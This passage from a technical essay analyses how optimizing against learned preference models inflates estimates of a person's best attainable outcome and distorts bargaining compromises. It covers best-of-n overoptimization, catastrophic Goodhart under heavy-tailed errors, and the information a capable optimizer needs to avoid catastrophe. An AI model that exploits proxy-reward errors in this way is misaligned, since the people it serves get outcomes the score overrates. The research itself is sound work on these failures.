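This is consistent with the earlier proof because the two arguments make different assumptions about the model. A model is *unbiased* if the scores of policies with a true utility of 3 average 3. It is *calibrated* if the true utilities of policies with a score of 3 average 3. No model with random errors can be both. In the example, the best policy is worth 3.24, but its calibrated score averages 1.62 because the model lowers all high scores, even when the policy's true utility is high. Whether the search overstates an ideal point therefore depends on which kind of score the model produces, and a developer who doesn't know this can't tell whether to correct the estimate up or down.

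It is hard to get a model that is calibrated where it matters. If a developer thinks the standard deviation of true utilities is 2 when it is really 1, the right discount seems to be 20%. The top score of 4.58 then becomes 3.67 instead of 2.29, so the estimate for the ideal point is again too high.

Checking calibration on ordinary outputs isn't enough either. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy so that its predicted choices fitted held-out gold labels as well as possible, and the gap remained. A single scaling factor can correct a model that is too confident in general, but not one that is accurate about most answers and wrong about the highest-scoring ones. For best-of-n, a developer would have to check calibration at the scores the search reaches. The best of 1,000 candidates typically comes from the top 0.1% of the starting policy's outputs, so the developer would have to draw about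 100,000 candidates to get 100 test cases from that range, then ask Ana about those 100. Training can produce policies whose outputs the starting policy would practically never generate, in which case sampling from the starting policy won't provide suitable test cases.

The calibrated-model reply therefore holds for an ideal preference model, but it gives little reason to trust an existing model's top score unless someone has tested that model on the kind of policy the search finds.

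### One pooled preference

The gold-model experiments are better evidence about people in general than about Ana, because none of them fits a separate model to each person or measures an individual's ideal point. The InstructGPT gold model combines many raters' judgments into one score. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also uses a single gold model, with 70 billion parameters. It finds that optimization resembles choosing among independent normal variables, which supports using simple examples like the one with a thousand policies.

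Pooling people's preferences changes what the search estimates. Suppose Ana's utilities for three plans are 10, 7 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 6 and 10. The averages are 5, 6.5 and 5, so the best pooled score is 6.5, although Ana and Ben each have a plan worth 10. Even a perfectly accurate pooled model would understate both people's best outcomes, so the errors of pooled models can't simply be carried over to individuals.

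Individuals also supply much less data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxies predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance, and few people would answer 2,000 questions about a farm. A personal model might need far fewer answers if it started from one fitted to many people. But it would then probably rely on what most people like wherever Ana hasn't given an opinion, including for the unusual plans at the top of her scale.

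The gold model's labels always match its own scores by construction, but people sometimes choose an option that only appears to be what they want. Because the setup leaves out this error, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation, the gaps they measured may be smaller than those a real person would experience.

Inflation would be hard to measure for one person even if she had unlimited patience. An experimenter could measure the disappointment by showing Ana the winning plan and finding out what it is worth to her. Separating inflation from regret would also require the value of her best attainable plan, which is the number the search was meant to find. Any plan she likes better than the winner gives a lower limit for that value, and each further improvement lowers the maximum possible inflation.

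## How the estimate changes with the strength of the optimizer

Suppose the AI estimates Ana's ideal point twice, once from the best of ten plans and once from the best of 10,000. The second estimate will almost certainly be higher, although the AI's options on the farm, and therefore her true ideal point, are the same both times. The estimate rises partly because the larger sample contains better plans, and partly because it contains plans that the preference model overrates by more.

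### Better plans and larger errors

The table shows the two causes separately. It extends the thousand-policy example to other sample sizes, with true utilities and the noisy model's errors both still standard normal.

| Candidates | Divergence | Best plan in the sample | Top score of the noisy model | True utility of its winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
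| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The noisy model's top score rises by 3.27 between the first row and the last, but the true value of the winning plan rises by only half as much. With a perfect model, the top score would equal the value of the best plan in the sample, so both would rise by the same amount.

If those 10,000 plans are everything the AI can do, Ana's ideal point is 3.85 on average. The estimate is too low by 1.67 with 10 candidates and by 0.30 with 100, then too high by 0.73 with 1,000 and by 1.60 with all 10,000. It passes the true value at just under 200 candidates, but we can't tell from the scores when this happens.

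### What a divergence budget can buy

The gains in the table get smaller with each tenfold increase in candidates. There is a general limit behind this, which applies to every search method and not just to best-of-n. Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of true utility under the starting policy $\pi_0$, and assume that these utilities are normally distributed. For any positive number $t$, define a reweighted policy

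$$\pi_t(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{t(U(x)-\mu)}}{\mathbb E_0\bigl[e^{t(U-\mu)}\bigr]}.$$

The divergence of any policy $\pi$ from $\pi_t$ can't be negative. Writing it out gives

$$0\le D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)=D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-t\,\bigl(\mathbb E_\pi[U]-\mu\bigr)+\log\mathbb E_0\bigl[e^{t(U-\mu)}\bigr].$$

For a normal distribution, the last term is $t^2\sigma^2/2$. If $\pi$ has a divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, then

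$$\mathbb E_\pi[U]-\mu\;\le\;\frac Kt+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, so no policy within the budget can gain more than that. The reweighted policy gains exactly that much.

The limits for the four divergences in the table are 1.67, 2.69, 3.44 and 4.05, so best-of-n with a perfect model comes close to the best possible result. Doubling the gain requires four times the divergence.

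The same argument limits how much the model score can rise, with the standard deviation of the scores in place of $\sigma$. Noise makes that standard deviation larger. In the table's example it is $\sqrt2$ instead of 1, so with a budget of 8 the score can rise by up to 5.66, while true utility can rise by at most 4.

### How much search the data support

A budget limits how hard the AI searches, but Ana's answers limit what it can find. Aouad and colleagues combined the two limits. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They proved that the gain in true utility is at most

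$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term in the minimum comes from counting the relevant responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The AI has no information about any others, so their expected utility is only average. Even if it learned the exact utility of every response in the data, it would be choosing the best of about $2pM$ normal draws, and the expected maximum of $N$ such draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. The limit therefore holds for any method of fitting a model, with or without noise in the answers.

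The proof assumes that true utilities are independent normal draws, that whoever picks the pairs doesn't know the utilities or which responses will be relevant, and that the starting policy doesn't depend on the utilities. Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because it implies that learning how much Ana likes one pond gives the AI no information about how much she likes another. The share $p$ only roughly represents how much answers about one situation help in others.

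A gain of roughly this size is achievable. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses gives their full ranking. For large budgets and data sets, choosing the highest-ranked relevant responses then yields a gain close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$. Since $\log\sqrt M$ is half of $\log M$, the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt2$.

If every plan is relevant, the upper limit for Ana, with her 400 answers, stops rising at a divergence of 6.7, or roughly 2,200 candidates, where it is 3.66 standard deviations. For Ben, with his 40 answers, it stops rising at 4.4, or roughly 220 candidates, where it is 2.97. These limits are well above what the AI could achieve by comparing every pair of plans. It could rank 28 plans that way with Ana's answers and nine with Ben's, and the best of those plans would be worth 2.01 and 1.49 standard deviations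 on average.

Choosing questions based on earlier answers should help. A knockout tournament without mistakes finds the best of 401 plans in 400 comparisons, and that plan is worth 2.97 on average. The theorem doesn't cover this method because the pairs compared depend on the utilities, and Aouad and colleagues leave it to future work.

### The experiment with 70 billion parameters

Aouad and colleagues then tested whether real preference models follow the same curve, using their 70-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. A smaller language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts on programming, mathematics, creative writing and other subjects. The researchers paired the answers, labeled each pair with the gold model, and fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers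 each, trying values of $n$ up to 8,192 and recording the highest average gold score the search reached.

They fitted these peaks with curves of the form $a+b\,f(M)$. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $f(M)=\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 98.9% and 97.2%. Replacing best-of-n with exponential reweighting, an idealized version of training with a divergence penalty, changed these figures by at most 0.2 percentage points.

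The experiment shows clearly that more data bring rapidly diminishing returns, but it hardly distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, which explained 99.0% in the first case. The tests covered only values of $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, a range over which $\sqrt{\log M}$ is nearly linear in $\log M$. With noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fits were looser. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ did slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$, at 95.4% against 95.1%. The researchers suspect that noise has to average out over more comparisons before the predicted curve appears.

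The result also applies imperfectly to Ana. The researchers enlarged the data sets by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment measured the benefit of learning about more situations, not of asking more questions about one farm. The gold scores for the four prompts they examined were skewed toward low values rather than normally distributed. The curve fits anyway, which suggests that it doesn't depend on an exact normal distribution.

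### After the data run out

In the proof that the gain is achievable, each response's model score is its expected utility given the data. This score is calibrated, so it levels off when true utility does. An uncalibrated score can keep rising after the true gain has stopped growing. The true gain stops growing sooner for someone who has answered fewer questions, because its limit depends on $M$.

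Suppose the model gives the exact value of 100 plans that Ana has compared, and a random score with the same spread to every other plan. If the AI searches only those 100 plans, the top score and the winner's true utility both average 2.51. If it searches 10,000 plans, including those 100, the top score averages 3.85. But the winner has only a 1% chance of being one of the 100, so its true utility averages about 0.04.

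The score of 3.85 is nevertheless correct for Ana's ideal point, because the best of 10,000 plans is worth that much to her on average. The model reached it only because the random scores happened to have the same spread as her utilities. With twice the spread, the score would have been 7.70. The limit that Aouad and colleagues proved applies to the plan the AI can identify for Ana. Her ideal point depends on what the AI can do, regardless of how few questions she has answered.

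This makes the limit a poor place to stop when estimating ideal points. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget proportional to $\log M$ for choosing a plan, which is sensible. But on a normalized scale, that budget would lower Ben's top because he answered fewer questions, as shrinkage does.

True utility may also fall at first and then rise as the search gets stronger, a pattern that Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking". An AI that stopped the search at the first sign of decline would miss the later improvement.

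### Errors with heavy tails

So far the errors have been normally distributed, which makes very large ones extremely rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential curve as $t$ grows. If scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, a divergence budget does not limit the average score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that some policies then have both an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

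These policies almost always behave normally but very rarely produce an output with an enormous score. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a million and average 2,000. A policy that raises this probability to 1% increases the average score by about 20, with a divergence of 0.08. A policy that instead raises the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also increases the average by about 20, with a divergence of only 0.00015. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 200.

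If the high scores are errors, Ana gets almost nothing from this, because the AI does what it did before at least 99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues call the result *catastrophic Goodhart*, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. But they also proved that weakening the penalty raises true utility if the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, and raises it without bound if utility has no upper limit. They point out that training may not find the harmful policies, which are only one family among those with high scores.

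In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens to best-of-n when true utility is bounded, as it surely is on a farm. Suppose half the plans are worth 1 to Ana and half are worth 0. A plan with a score of 5 is either a good one with an error of 4 or a bad one with an error of 5. The chance that it is good depends on how much more common errors of 4 are than errors of 5.

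With standard normal errors, the odds that the plan is good are about 90 to 1, and they improve as the score rises. With errors whose probability falls exponentially, the odds are 2.7 to 1 at every high score, so the winner's average utility levels off at 0.73. With the heavy tail from the previous example, the odds fall from about 2 to 1 at a score of 5 to 1.06 to 1 at a score of 50. An extreme score is then almost no evidence that the plan is good, so a very strong search does no better than picking at random.

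Strong optimization can do worse than choosing a plan at random if the model's errors are larger for bad plans than for good ones, even when the errors are normally distributed. The plans with the largest errors then get most of the high scores. Ana's model could plausibly have this problem, because the plans she would hate include drastic ones she has never had to judge.

Gui and colleagues confirmed these patterns in simulations with up to 512 candidates. True utility declined within that range for most of their heavy-tailed errors, but for the mildest it was still rising at 512, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall. An error confined to the top one-thousandth of outputs has little effect until the search draws about a thousand candidates. They advise never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest search tested.

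The evidence about real preference models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open-source models and found scores that looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. They also searched directly for text with a very high score, but the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Gui and colleagues tested learned models on 32 answers per prompt and found that failures at the top of the range were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, one model failed when it was given the answer without the question. The share of correct answers peaked at four candidates and was six percentage points lower at 256.

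None of these tests used a model of one person fitted to a few hundred answers. Light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also expect that real errors are not independent of true utility.

Changing the measure of divergence gives some protection against rare, overrated outputs. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which puts a heavier penalty on making a very rare output common. When the Rényi divergence is capped, the average score stays bounded for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones, such as those where the probability of a score above $t$ falls like $e^{-\sqrt t}$. The class does not include power laws like $1/t^2$. One member of the Rényi family is closely related to the chi-squared penalty of Huang and colleagues and limits these outputs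 for the same reason.

### Capable agents and fixed objectives

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the strongest possible optimizer, an AI that knows exactly what every policy would cause and picks the policy with the highest score. It examines how much information about a person's preferences the score must contain for such a search to be safe.

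They compare its result with two others. An AI that picks a policy without any knowledge does little, so the world stays about as good as people have made it. A fully capable AI that maximizes a score unrelated to anyone's wishes rearranges the world, and the true value of the result is probably close to 0. They call an outcome catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that lies between the values of these two results.

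Let $\varepsilon$ be the average true value under the unrelated score plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, take the highest probability with which the AI could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face, and let $a$ be the largest of these averages. To keep the expected result at or above the threshold, the score must contain at least

$$\frac1a\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{\varepsilon}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

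bits of information about the person's preferences. With $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $a$ equal to one in a million, that is 2.3 million bits. A choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so Ana would have to answer at least 2.3 million questions.

The number is so large because nobody knows in advance which outcomes the AI will be able to reach. If a given good outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the score has to be right about something like a million alternatives, so that whichever one the AI can reach is good.

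The theorem assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, that these values are unrelated to what is attainable, and that the score is fixed before the AI learns about its environment. Each assumption is open to challenge. Ana's wishes are mostly about things farms can produce, so they are related to what is attainable. The theorem also doesn't cover an AI that keeps asking her questions as it learns, which Marklund and colleagues suggest as a remedy.

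The paper relaxes the independence assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters with equal value, so that learning about one outcome reveals the value of its whole cluster. The formula stays the same, but $a$ becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. The paper argues that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. That is reasonable for narrow clusters but hard to accept for a broad one like "a farm with many birds", because the AI could probably bring about some version of it in almost any environment. With $a=0.5$, the requirement falls to five bits.

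Aouad and colleagues predict a plateau and Marklund and colleagues predict a disaster, although both assume independent utilities. Their predictions differ because their models have different starting points. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the starting policy produces average outcomes, so a search that has run out of information does no worse on average than that policy. In Marklund and colleagues' model, doing very little preserves a world much better than a random outcome, and a capable AI can destroy that world.

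To estimate an ideal point, the AI only simulates the winning policy, so nobody has to live with the result. But an uncalibrated model may give a ruined farm the highest score. Marklund and colleagues also proved that for any amount of information, however small, some score and some limited strength of optimization beat doing nothing. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", but it doesn't specify how strong the optimizer should be. Their follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), again measures harm against what would happen without the AI rather than against the best case.

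### When the search is too weak

Engineers who optimize several objectives at once can usually score each design exactly, but they still get the ideal point wrong. The ideal point is the best attainable value of each objective, and they need it to put the objectives on a common scale. Most algorithms estimate it with the best values found so far. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Enhanced Ideal Objective Vector Estimation for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* that this works only on easy problems, where even random designs spread out widely enough to reach the extremes. In a standard truss-design problem, 10,000 random designs clustered near the middle of the frontier and missed both ends.

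Their method runs a separate search for each objective alongside the main algorithm. Each search gives almost all the weight to its own objective and a small weight to the others, which keeps it from accepting a design that is needlessly bad for them. They added the method to three existing algorithms and tested each with and without it on 16 problems designed to be hard in this way. It significantly reduced the error in 46 of 48 comparisons. On one two-objective problem, the first algorithm's error fell from 0.18 to 0.009, where 1 means missing one objective by the full range of its values on the frontier. The extra searches used 10% to 57% of all evaluations.

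This supports searching for each owner separately, as the procedure for Ana and Ben does, instead of recording the best scores seen while looking for a compromise. A weak search also lowers some people's estimates more than others'. In some of the test problems, random designs easily reached the best value of one objective but stayed far from the best value of the other. On the farm, where the starting policy picks Ben's favourite plan a hundred times as often as Ana's, a hundred candidates include his with 99% probability and hers with 5%. With 10,000 candidates, the probability of including hers also reaches 99%.

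Some engineering algorithms compensate for an incomplete search by setting the ideal point a little beyond the best value found and reducing this margin as the search continues. With a learned preference model, the estimate may already be too high, and adding a margin could make it worse. The AI would first have to find out whether its estimate is too low or too high, for instance by asking Ana to judge the top-scoring plans from searches with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates. If her judgments rise about as fast as the model's scores, the AI should search further. If only the scores rise, a longer search mostly adds error.

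Gui and colleagues automated a similar check. They use half of the data to compare the true value of the top-scoring candidates with the average true value of all candidates. If the top candidates are worse, they choose a cap on $n$ and use the other half to test whether the cap helps. The check depends only on the order of the scores, because best-of-n does too. It can therefore show that a stronger search picks worse plans for Ana, but not how far the top score is from her ideal point.

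## What a wrong ideal point does to the final compromise

If the AI overstates Ana's ideal point, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives her more than it should and relative utilitarianism gives her less. Both rules divide her utilities by the inflated number, so every plan looks like a smaller share of what she could have had. Kalai-Smorodinsky equalizes everyone's shares, so it gives her more to make up the difference. Relative utilitarianism adds the shares up, so each improvement for her counts for less.

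### The same error under both rules

Take the quarter circle $u_1^2+u_2^2=1$ again, with both lower anchors at 0 and both true ideal points at 1. Suppose the AI sets Ana's ideal point at 1.5 and gets everything else right.

Kalai-Smorodinsky now requires $u_1/1.5=u_2$. Substituting $u_1=1.5\,u_2$ into the equation of the circle gives $3.25\,u_2^2=1$, so $u_2=0.555$ and $u_1=0.832$.

Relative utilitarianism now maximizes $u_1/1.5+u_2$, so its solution is the point where the frontier's slope is $-1/1.5$ instead of $-1$. The circle's slope is $-u_1/u_2$, so $u_2=1.5\,u_1$ and the solution is (0.555, 0.832).

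The two answers are mirror images for any overstatement. If the AI multiplies Ana's ideal point by $k$, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives her $k/\sqrt{1+k^2}$ and relative utilitarianism gives her $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$.

On the straight frontier $u_1+u_2=1$, Kalai-Smorodinsky again sets $u_1=1.5\,u_2$, which gives (0.6, 0.4). Under relative utilitarianism, moving one unit of utility from Ben to Ana subtracts 1 from the sum and adds only 0.67, so Ben gets everything.

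| Frontier | Rule | Correct ideal points | Ana's set at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.832, 0.555) |
| Quarter circle | Relative utilitarianism | (0.707, 0.707) | (0.555, 0.832) |
| Straight line | Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Straight line | Relative utilitarianism | any point | (0, 1) |

An overstatement of 1% would have the same effect on the last row. Under relative utilitarianism this isn't a mistake, because every point on the line has a true sum of 1. On the quarter circle, the error lowers the true sum, which is the rule's own objective, by only 2%, from 1.414 to 1.387. The smaller of the two shares under Kalai-Smorodinsky falls by 22%. A sum is nearly flat around its maximum, so small errors reduce the total only slightly, even when they move a lot of utility from one person to another.

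*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* uses a frontier that makes the jumps easy to see, a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, $\varepsilon$), where $\varepsilon$ is small. With correct ideal points, relative utilitarianism picks (1, $\varepsilon$) because the sum there is slightly above 1. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and the AI overstates Ana's ideal point by 6%, the rule switches to (0, 1), and Ana's utility falls from 1, her best outcome, to 0. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the same error would only raise her utility from 0.513 to 0.528.

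Nash's rule doesn't depend on the ideal point, but Kalai-Smorodinsky does by design. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) explains that supporters of Kalai-Smorodinsky consider it fairer than Nash's rule because someone with better options should end up better off. But overrating a person's options affects the compromise in the same way as actually improving them.

### When the overrated plan is also on the table

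So far, the AI has overestimated Ana's best outcome as 1.5 but has had the correct frontier. But the 1.5 presumably came from some plan, which the AI can also use in the compromise. Suppose Ana's favourite plan is truly worth 1 to her and 0 to Ben, the model scores it 1.5 for her, and the AI can choose between plans by lottery.

The AI now believes it can reach points beyond the circle by mixing the overrated plan with a plan worth (0.667, 0.745). Kalai-Smorodinsky picks a lottery between these two plans, with a 23% chance of the overrated one. The AI expects this lottery to be worth 0.859 to Ana, but it is actually worth 0.744 to her and 0.573 to Ben. Compared with the correct compromise, Ben loses 0.134 and Ana gains only 0.037, so her gain doesn't offset most of his loss. Relative utilitarianism still picks (0.555, 0.832), since adding the overrated plan to the mix doesn't raise the sum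 it maximizes.

### When the errors cancel

If the AI doubles both owners' ideal points, all normalized utilities halve and neither rule's choice changes. The choice can change only if the AI overstates one owner's ideal point by a larger factor than the other's.

The normal model from the earlier examples shows when to expect one. Put each person's lower anchor at the average policy, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of true utility across policies and $s$ that of the model's errors. With $N$ policies, the ideal point is on average $\sigma m_N$ above the anchor and the top score is $\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}\,m_N$ above it. The AI therefore overstates the gap by the factor

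$$k=\frac{\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}{\sigma}=\sqrt{1+\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}}.$$

The factor does not depend on the number of policies. If the ratio of error variance to signal variance is the same for both people, the factor is too, and the average overstatement does not move the compromise. This holds even if Ana's preferences are much stronger than Ben's on the raw scale, as long as her errors are larger in the same proportion.

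With $\sigma=1$ for both, error standard deviations of 0.5 for Ana and 2 for Ben make the AI overstate their ideal points by factors of 1.12 and 2.24. Ben's factor is twice Ana's, so on the quarter circle, Kalai-Smorodinsky gives Ana 0.447 and Ben 0.894, while relative utilitarianism gives Ana 0.894 and Ben 0.447.

In the normal model, shrinking the scores reverses the bias without reducing it, because the top shrunk score is the true ideal point divided by $k$. In the earlier case with 400 answers from Ana and 40 from Ben, $k$ is 1.12 for Ana and 1.41 for Ben. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives Ana 0.62 and Ben 0.78 with the raw top scores, but 0.78 and 0.62 after shrinkage. Dividing each raw gap by its own $k$ would give the right answer, provided the AI knows both variances and the errors are normal.

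The cancellation depends on where the lower anchor is. Suppose both owners have the true ideal point and top score from the thousand-policy example, 3.24 and 4.58 above average. If Ana's anchor is at the average, her gap is overestimated by a factor of 1.41. If Ben's anchor is a fallback worth 1.24 more than the average policy, his true gap is 2.00 and his estimated gap is 3.34, a factor of 1.67. The error is 1.34 for both owners, but it is larger relative to Ben's gap because he has less to gain.

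### People with little to gain

Han and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind for their groups of workers. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the estimated accuracy of any predictor for any group, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest gain over the baseline that any group could achieve with its own best predictor. If $\varepsilon$ is below $\Delta/4$, the worst-off group's share of its possible gain falls short of the best achievable value by at most a constant times $\varepsilon/\Delta$.

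A short calculation shows where the division by $\Delta$ comes from. Let $A$ be a person's true gain from a policy over the lower anchor, $A^*$ the largest gain possible, and $\hat A$ and $\hat A^*$ the estimates. If every score, including the anchor's, is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, both estimated gains are within $2\varepsilon$. For a policy whose estimated share $\hat A/\hat A^*$ is between 0 and 1,

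$$\left|\frac{\hat A}{\hat A^*}-\frac{A}{A^*}\right|=\frac{1}{A^*}\left|(\hat A-A)-\frac{\hat A}{\hat A^*}\bigl(\hat A^*-A^*\bigr)\right|\le\frac{4\varepsilon}{A^*}.$$

The AI may overrate the policy it picks by up to $4\varepsilon/\Delta$ and underrate the one it should have picked by the same amount, so the worst-off person can lose up to $8\varepsilon/\Delta$.

Suppose Ana can gain 8 over her lower anchor, while Ben, who has a generous offer from a neighbour, can gain only 0.5. If the AI overstates both ideal points by 0.2 on each person's own scale, it overstates Ana's possible gain by 2.5% and Ben's by 40%. With a quarter-circle frontier on the correct normalized scale, Kalai-Smorodinsky would then give Ben 0.81 of his possible gain and Ana 0.59 of hers. Relative utilitarianism would instead give Ben too little.

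In Han and colleagues' setting, estimation error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ data points. A group with a tenth as much to gain, like the white workers in the North Dakota example, therefore needs about a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee. Han and colleagues can combine one group's error with another's gain because both are measured in accuracy. Ana and Ben have no common unit, so the meaningful quantity for each is their own error divided by their own possible gain.

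The bound assumes that errors are small for *every* policy the search could choose. This assumption is reasonable for a linear model of income, but a preference model may be very wrong about ten flooded hectares, and one such policy makes $\varepsilon$ so large that the bound is uninformative. Han and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees of this type fail for overparameterized models, which have more parameters than their data can determine. Preference models built from language models are usually overparameterized.

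For Kalai-Smorodinsky, such a bound limits how much the worst-off person can lose, while a similar bound for relative utilitarianism limits only the loss in the sum. On the straight frontier, Ana can lose everything without changing the sum.

### Rough anchors in an engineering search

Mogami and Tanabe (2026), in *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest*, tested the effect of replacing the true ends of a scale with estimates. They compared two versions of an evolutionary algorithm that searches for designs near a user-specified target, such as a certain combination of cost and weight. The first version measures distance to the target in the original units. The second normalizes each objective using the best and worst values among the good designs in its current population.

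On four standard test problems, both objectives had the same scale, so the two versions had the same target designs and should have performed about equally well. Over 31 runs, the normalizing version's average error was 4 to 11 times the other version's on three problems and slightly smaller on the fourth. As its designs gathered in one part of the frontier, the best and worst values among them became worse estimates of the true extremes. This shifted the apparent position of the target, so the next designs gathered in the wrong place and made the estimates even less accurate.

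In the run that Mogami and Tanabe examined closely, the final designs lay on the true frontier but far from the target, so someone checking only for waste would have found nothing wrong. A compromise based on a wrong ideal point can be just as hard to spot, because nobody can improve it for one owner without hurting the other.

Ana and Ben still need normalization. When Mogami and Tanabe made one objective ten times as large as the other and defined the target on the true normalized scale, the normalizing version came closer to the target on all four problems, though it still missed. They suggest adding a search for the extremes of the frontier. Tanabe (2023), in *Investigating Normalization in Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point*, had already found that algorithms that concentrate on a target estimate both ends of the scale much less accurately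 than algorithms that explore the whole frontier.

Both studies add support for a separate search for each owner, but the evidence is indirect because the algorithms used the exact value of every design, their estimated scales were too narrow instead of inflated, and both ends of those scales were wrong at once.

### Seeming hard or easy to please

If Ana knows which rule the AI uses, she can distort its estimate of her best attainable outcome in her favor. She gains by seeming hard to satisfy under Kalai-Smorodinsky, and by seeming easy to satisfy under relative utilitarianism.

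On the quarter circle with lotteries, suppose Ben is honest and Ana lies only about her favourite plan. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, she does best by exaggerating its value by 27%, which raises her true utility from 0.707 to 0.786. If she claims the plan is worth twice its true value, she gets 0.691, less than if she were honest, because the AI overestimates how happy a modest chance of the plan will make her and gives her too little of everything else. If the AI can't use lotteries, larger exaggerations no longer hurt her, and she can bring her true utility as close to 1 as she likes.

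Under relative utilitarianism, she benefits from hiding how much she would enjoy her best plans. If she claims that nothing above 0.786 would make her any happier, the AI believes that 0.786 would satisfy her completely, so it gives her 0.786 and Ben 0.618.

A person can exploit the inflation in top scores without lying about any particular plan. Careless answers raise the error variance in her model, which also raises her factor $k$ unless the AI corrects for it. A higher $k$ helps her under Kalai-Smorodinsky but hurts her under relative utilitarianism. Answering carelessly is risky because it also makes it harder for the AI to find plans she likes.

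When everyone misreports their preferences strategically, the two rules can lead to the same result. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied two people dividing several goods, who could report any utility functions that were increasing and showed no taste for risk. He proved that, for a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai-Smorodinsky, one equilibrium is roughly the division they would reach by trading in a market with equal budgets. In *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, Sobel (1998) proved the same for relative utilitarianism with any number of people, and gave conditions that rule out any other equilibrium in which people don't randomize their reports.

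In those equilibria, the reported ideal points are only tactics. Owners who answer a few hundred questions about meadows would probably lie less skilfully, so the rule would favour whichever of them lies better.

### Putting a claim to the test

Peitler designed a bargaining game in which players don't benefit from inflating their claims. Each player proposes an option together with a number between 0 and 1 for every player, claiming how good the option is for that player relative to their best outcome. If all proposals are identical, the group adopts the option. If there are two different proposals, the players decide in turn whether to accept the one with the larger total, starting with those who proposed something else. Equal totals lead to the disagreement outcome.

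If a player rejects the option, there is a probability equal to its claimed value to them that they get to choose any outcome. Otherwise, everyone gets the disagreement outcome. With the player's best outcome worth 1 and disagreement worth 0, rejecting is worth the claimed value. A player therefore rejects any option whose value to them someone has overstated.

Suppose disagreement is worth 0 to both owners, and half and half is worth 0.7 to Ana and 0.6 to Ben. Ana proposes half and half and reports those values, which total 1.3. Ben proposes all wheat and claims that it is worth 0.4 to her and 1 to him, which totals 1.4. All wheat is really worth 0 to Ana, so she rejects it and takes a 40% chance of all meadow. Ben gets nothing whether or not she gets the meadow, so he would have been better off agreeing to half and half.

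If there are three or more different proposals, the option with the largest total below the number of players wins. Somebody then has a reason to deviate, so this cannot happen in equilibrium. Peitler proves that the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the relative utilitarian options that leave every player better off than disagreement. On the straight frontier, this rules out giving Ana nothing, but it allows giving her 1%.

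*Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Miyagawa, 2002) describes a four-stage game for two people that implements the Kalai-Smorodinsky, relative utilitarian or Nash solution, depending on the rules of one stage. Here too, a player who rejects an offer gets a chance of their favourite outcome instead, so nobody has to report an ideal point.

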